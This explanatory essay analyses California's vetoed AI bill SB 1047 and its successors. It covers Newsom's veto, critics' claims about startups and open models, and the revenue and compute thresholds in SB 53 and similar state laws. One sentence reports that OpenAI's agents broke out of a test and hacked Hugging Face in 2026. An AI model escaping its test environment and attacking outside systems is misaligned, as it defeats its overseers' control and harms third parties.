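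On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill: Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They argued that developers could not completely control what people did with their products, and that trying to certify outcomes could undermine users' privacy. This was a fair complaint about the July text, which required "reasonable assurance" and sworn certificates, but on the day they sent the letter an Assembly committee approved amendments that replaced both.

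Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to the members in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill protected open developers because anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model took over responsibility for its safety. The final text also required 3×10^25 FLOP, so spending $10 million alone would not have been enough. More importantly, stripping out a model's safeguards costs a tiny fraction of that amount. The rule would therefore have protected an open developer such as Meta if a rich company made mistakes with its model, but not from the kind of misuse that worried the bill's critics.

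Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" on 16 August. According to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024), she wanted California to enable "small entrepreneurs and academia – not Big Tech – to dominate". In the quoted passages, she does not explain how the bill would hinder that.

Lofgren and Eshoo took account of the amendments in their letter of 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Assembly speaker, crediting Wiener with "great improvements" but still opposing the bill. They objected to one of its main selling points, that only a few large companies would have to comply. They argued that those companies would have the most reason to influence the rules and could use them to protect their position.

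There was already some evidence of this influence. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that Wiener had accepted several amendments from Anthropic, a San Francisco developer likely to train covered models. But those amendments mostly softened the bill, so they are weak evidence of a plan to hurt smaller rivals. The bill also barred members of the Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

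The bill's test of reasonable care could also have harmed small developers, though less obviously, because it partly depended on what developers of similarly powerful models did. If most of them kept their weights private, a developer that released its weights could have looked careless by comparison. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted in a comment on the veto letter that the safest legal strategy would be to copy everyone else. The two congresswomen wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to comply with the same requirements as large ones. That might have reduced the large firms' influence, but it could also have imposed on startups the duties that the thresholds were meant to spare them.

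Some of the members who opposed the bill supported parts of it. Lofgren backed CalCompute and the whistleblower protections from the start, and she and Eshoo later praised the new public reporting requirements. Khanna told SiliconANGLE (2024) that he agreed "wholeheartedly" on the need for legislation. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked members who had opposed the bill to pass whistleblower protections in Congress, as MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

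People on both sides questioned the critics' motives. Li had co-founded a startup, World Labs, with funding from Andreessen Horowitz. Politico reported speculation that Pelosi opposed Wiener because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress, but Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". On the other side, Wiener's office helped place Bengio's article. These connections are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't change what the shutdown clause means.

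### Who releases open models now

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can observe whether it would have stopped large developers from releasing open models. But Meta, the company at the center of the argument, departed from its open Llama series anyway when it introduced a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) attributes the change to competition, as Llama had fallen behind and Mark Zuckerberg wanted to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic more directly. Small developers' access to Meta's best work was therefore never secure, even without a liability law. Liability could still have done harm by giving a wavering company another reason to close its models.

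Small developers still had open models to use, but most of the good ones came from China. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The leading open models were not far behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that they trailed by four to seven months in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

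A California law that discouraged Meta from releasing open models would therefore still have left startups with alternatives. The law would have been difficult to enforce against a laboratory in Beijing, and anyone could still have downloaded that laboratory's weights. But Chinese models are an imperfect substitute for many customers. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance. This makes Lofgren's fear that the bill would damage American competitiveness look more reasonable than the claim that it would deprive small developers of all open models.

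Meta has since released open models again, including the small Muse Glimmer and, on 15 October 2026, Muse Spark Open, the strongest American open model by a wide margin. Before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta gave it extra safety training, which Lambert estimates lowered its score on a widely used index of model performance by about one point. Its license requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to make a separate agreement to use it in their products, but few small developers would have that much revenue.

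Meta could probably have released Muse Spark Open, its best open model two years after the veto, without taking on any of SB 1047's duties. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters in use at once, multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives the 3.8×10^25 FLOP mentioned earlier. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so to reach the bill's threshold it would have needed 10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.2×10^10), or about 400 trillion tokens, roughly 25 times as many as Llama. The formula leaves out compute from later stages of training, but that compute would have had to be enormous to make up the difference.

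## Newsom's veto and the use of size thresholds since

In his message to the state Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, and he never mentioned startups or open models. By contrast, most of the people who asked for a veto had argued that the bill would burden too many developers.

### The veto message

Newsom first questioned the size test, asking whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and the number of computations needed to develop it, or on a system's actual risks. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". That would be a serious fault in a state's only AI law, but Newsom also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. SB 1047 also left the legislature free to regulate smaller models.

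He then warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. This is plausible in biology. President Biden's executive order set a second threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. SB 1047 had no equivalent. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, that much compute costs about $139,000, which many university laboratories and young biotech companies can afford. A law based on Newsom's point could therefore have covered small developers that SB 1047 did not.

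Newsom came closest to the startups' complaint in the same sentence of the message, where he wrote that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement". According to Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Newsom was echoing technology leaders who had said the bill would stifle the AI boom. But Newsom did not say whose innovation he meant or how the bill would hold it back.

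Newsom next objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. A developer could not have escaped the duties by selling its model only for writing emails. But the duties concerned critical harms, and a business that used the model for emails would have had no duties under the bill. Andrew Ng had also wanted rules for applications instead of models. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that such rules come too late once a developer has built an unsafe system.

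Newsom wanted a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where AI's capabilities and risks are heading, but he did not say how much evidence would have been enough. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and accepted that it might have to act without Congress. The bill already provided for yearly revisions of its FLOP thresholds.

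### Whether a use-based law would spare small developers

A law based on use can burden a small company more directly than SB 1047 would have. Suppose a ten-person startup pays for access to another company's model and sells software that ranks job applicants. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on this startup, but a law on high-risk uses probably would, since hiring is a standard example of such a use. Colorado has passed such a law, which places a duty of care on companies that deploy AI systems as well as those that develop them.

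Defenders of such a law argue that legislators can write it to limit the burden on small companies. Most startups don't make products that decide who gets a job or a loan, so they would have no duties under it. Legislators could also exempt the smallest firms that do. Federal workplace rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records, and the European Union reserves its strictest rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

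An exemption like this makes sense for hiring software, because a company with few customers can treat only a limited number of applicants unfairly. It makes much less sense for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, because a single user could cause the harm. Exempting small developers is therefore compatible with Newsom's objection about use, but mostly incompatible with his objection that small models could be dangerous too.

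### Wiener's response

Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He also wrote on social media that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported. The veto also hurt small developers because it ended CalCompute, the public computing cluster, until a later law revived it.

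Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office as the bill moved through the legislature. Lobbyists on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities had pressed Newsom before he decided. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested that the governor's office might have chosen the safer course after hearing so many warnings of a "chilling effect". Kousser was guessing, but if he was right, the complaints about startups may have mattered more than the veto message shows.

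### The expert group's advice on thresholds

In September 2024, Newsom asked three academics for a report on how California should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Governor of California (2025) described the task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis", nearly the same wording as in the veto message.

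The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the letter asking for a veto, was a senior adviser. Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill, reviewed the draft. The report took no position on any particular law.

Its chapter on thresholds compares tests based on the developer (such as revenue or headcount), the cost of training, the model's measured capabilities, and its impact (such as the number of users). The authors advised legislators to choose a test that fits the law's purpose. An exemption based on revenue or headcount may be appropriate if the goal is to encourage startups. But they warned against relying on ordinary measures of company size, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organization could build a very influential model, and because a size test might also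 cover a huge firm from another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

Bommasani and colleagues also concluded that legislators should not use training compute alone. Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it doesn't measure how widely people will use the model. Better methods also let developers achieve more with the same compute. They thought a compute threshold might work best as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

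SB 1047's second condition was the cost of the same compute, so it did little to answer this criticism. Tests of dangerous capabilities would come closer to measuring the actual risk. But a small developer would get the results only after training, and might have to pay for the tests just to learn whether the law applies. The authors added that experts had not settled which tests to trust.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, but regulators can also consider other evidence, such as test results or whether at least 10,000 businesses use the model.

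### The laws that followed

In July 2025, Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, around the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but not to meet a standard of care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes that narrowness to lobbying by the technology industry.

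New York's RAISE Act originally used a test like SB 1047's, based on $100 million of training compute, but later amendments brought the Act close to SB 53. The table's New York column draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
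| Cost or revenue line | Over $100 million of training compute | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No duty of care; fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the developer's own framework | No duty of care; fines for breaking the disclosure rules |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required | Not required |
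| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

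### How a revenue test protects small companies

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, and only they face fines. Other frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious incidents.

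In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September, the legislature had raised it to $500 million and dropped the bill's audit requirement.

Unlike the revenue test, SB 1047's test was based on how much a model cost. The difference matters most for a company that has raised a lot of money but has little revenue. The examples below assume a price of $2 per chip-hour unless the table gives another.

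| Developer | Under SB 1047 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with no revenue that trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP for $278 million | All duties | Lighter duties |
| Company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP for $90 million, at $1.08 per chip-hour | No duties | All duties |
| Startup with no revenue that spends $50 million fine-tuning a covered model | All duties | No duties |
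| Company with $600 million in revenue that uses another company's model through an API | No duties | No duties |

SB 53 does not cover the fine-tuning startup because the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. The startup's $50 million buys about 3.6×10^25 FLOP, which is enough to meet SB 1047's fine-tuning test but well short of SB 53's threshold of 10^26.

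A revenue test is also easier to apply. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and an outsider can check the figure against its accounts. But the test doesn't exempt a rich university such as Stanford, which takes in billions of dollars a year, so only the compute threshold exempts its laboratories. The test also regulates a low-revenue company with a very powerful model most lightly, which is the problem the expert group had illustrated with DeepSeek.

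SB 53's thresholds are harder to change than SB 1047's would have been. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend that the legislature change them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents this review as a safeguard against the law gradually covering more developers as computing gets cheaper.

### Where the opponents stood, and what has happened since

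Some of SB 1047's critics were milder about SB 53. Li had helped write the report behind it, though that was not an endorsement of the law. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said some of its provisions took account of startups, but objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, praised the bill, though he no longer spoke for the incubator. OpenAI opposed SB 53, as it had SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed it.

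There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has harmed small developers. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on them, and any effect would be hard to detect because the law imposes developer duties only on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 is also less likely than SB 1047 to affect small developers indirectly, because it does not make large developers liable for what other people do with their open models.

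The main complaint in 2026 has been that SB 53 does too little. During the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. That depends partly on whether the models involved were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

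OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Two months later, his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar helped write, lists which companies such rules should cover as one of the choices California still has to make in carrying out SB 53.

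### The compute line in 2026

Andreessen Horowitz predicted in 2024 that growth in computing would soon push many more models over SB 1047's thresholds. At Anthropic, better methods have kept most models below 10^26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories agree on shared limits in order to slow down together.

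LessWrong user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

SB 1047 would therefore have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, unless Anthropic had made them by further training a covered model. From 2027, the agency could have lowered the FLOP threshold to cover similar new models, but only those that cost more than $100 million to train, because it had no power to change that condition. Suppose one Claude model used 8×10^25 FLOP and another used 5×10^25. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour, the first would have cost about $152 million and the second about $95 million. A lower FLOP threshold could have covered new models of the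 first size but not the second.

Newsom was right that a model below the bill's threshold could be as capable as one above it. But he was writing about smaller, specialized models, and Claude models are general-purpose. Anthropic also doesn't resemble a small developer. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Kaplan's disclosure is better evidence that training compute is a poor measure of capability.

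Other figures from Anthropic suggest the same about initial training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 to 149. These comparisons are rough, because the companies used different data and the tests were not identical, but later training clearly made a large difference.

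Newsom's point could still become more relevant to small developers. If methods like Anthropic's spread, a startup might train a very capable model with 2×10^25 FLOP, or about $38 million at the same price. A law that tested for capability would then cover that startup, which SB 1047 would have exempted.

SB 53 has the same gap, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a "frontier model" no matter how much its developer earns. A Michigan proposal, House Bill 4668, avoids this by having no compute threshold. It would cover any organization that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. This test would include Anthropic but exclude a startup whose only large expense was a $6 million model. It would also exclude a small laboratory's cheap biological model,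 even if it were dangerous.
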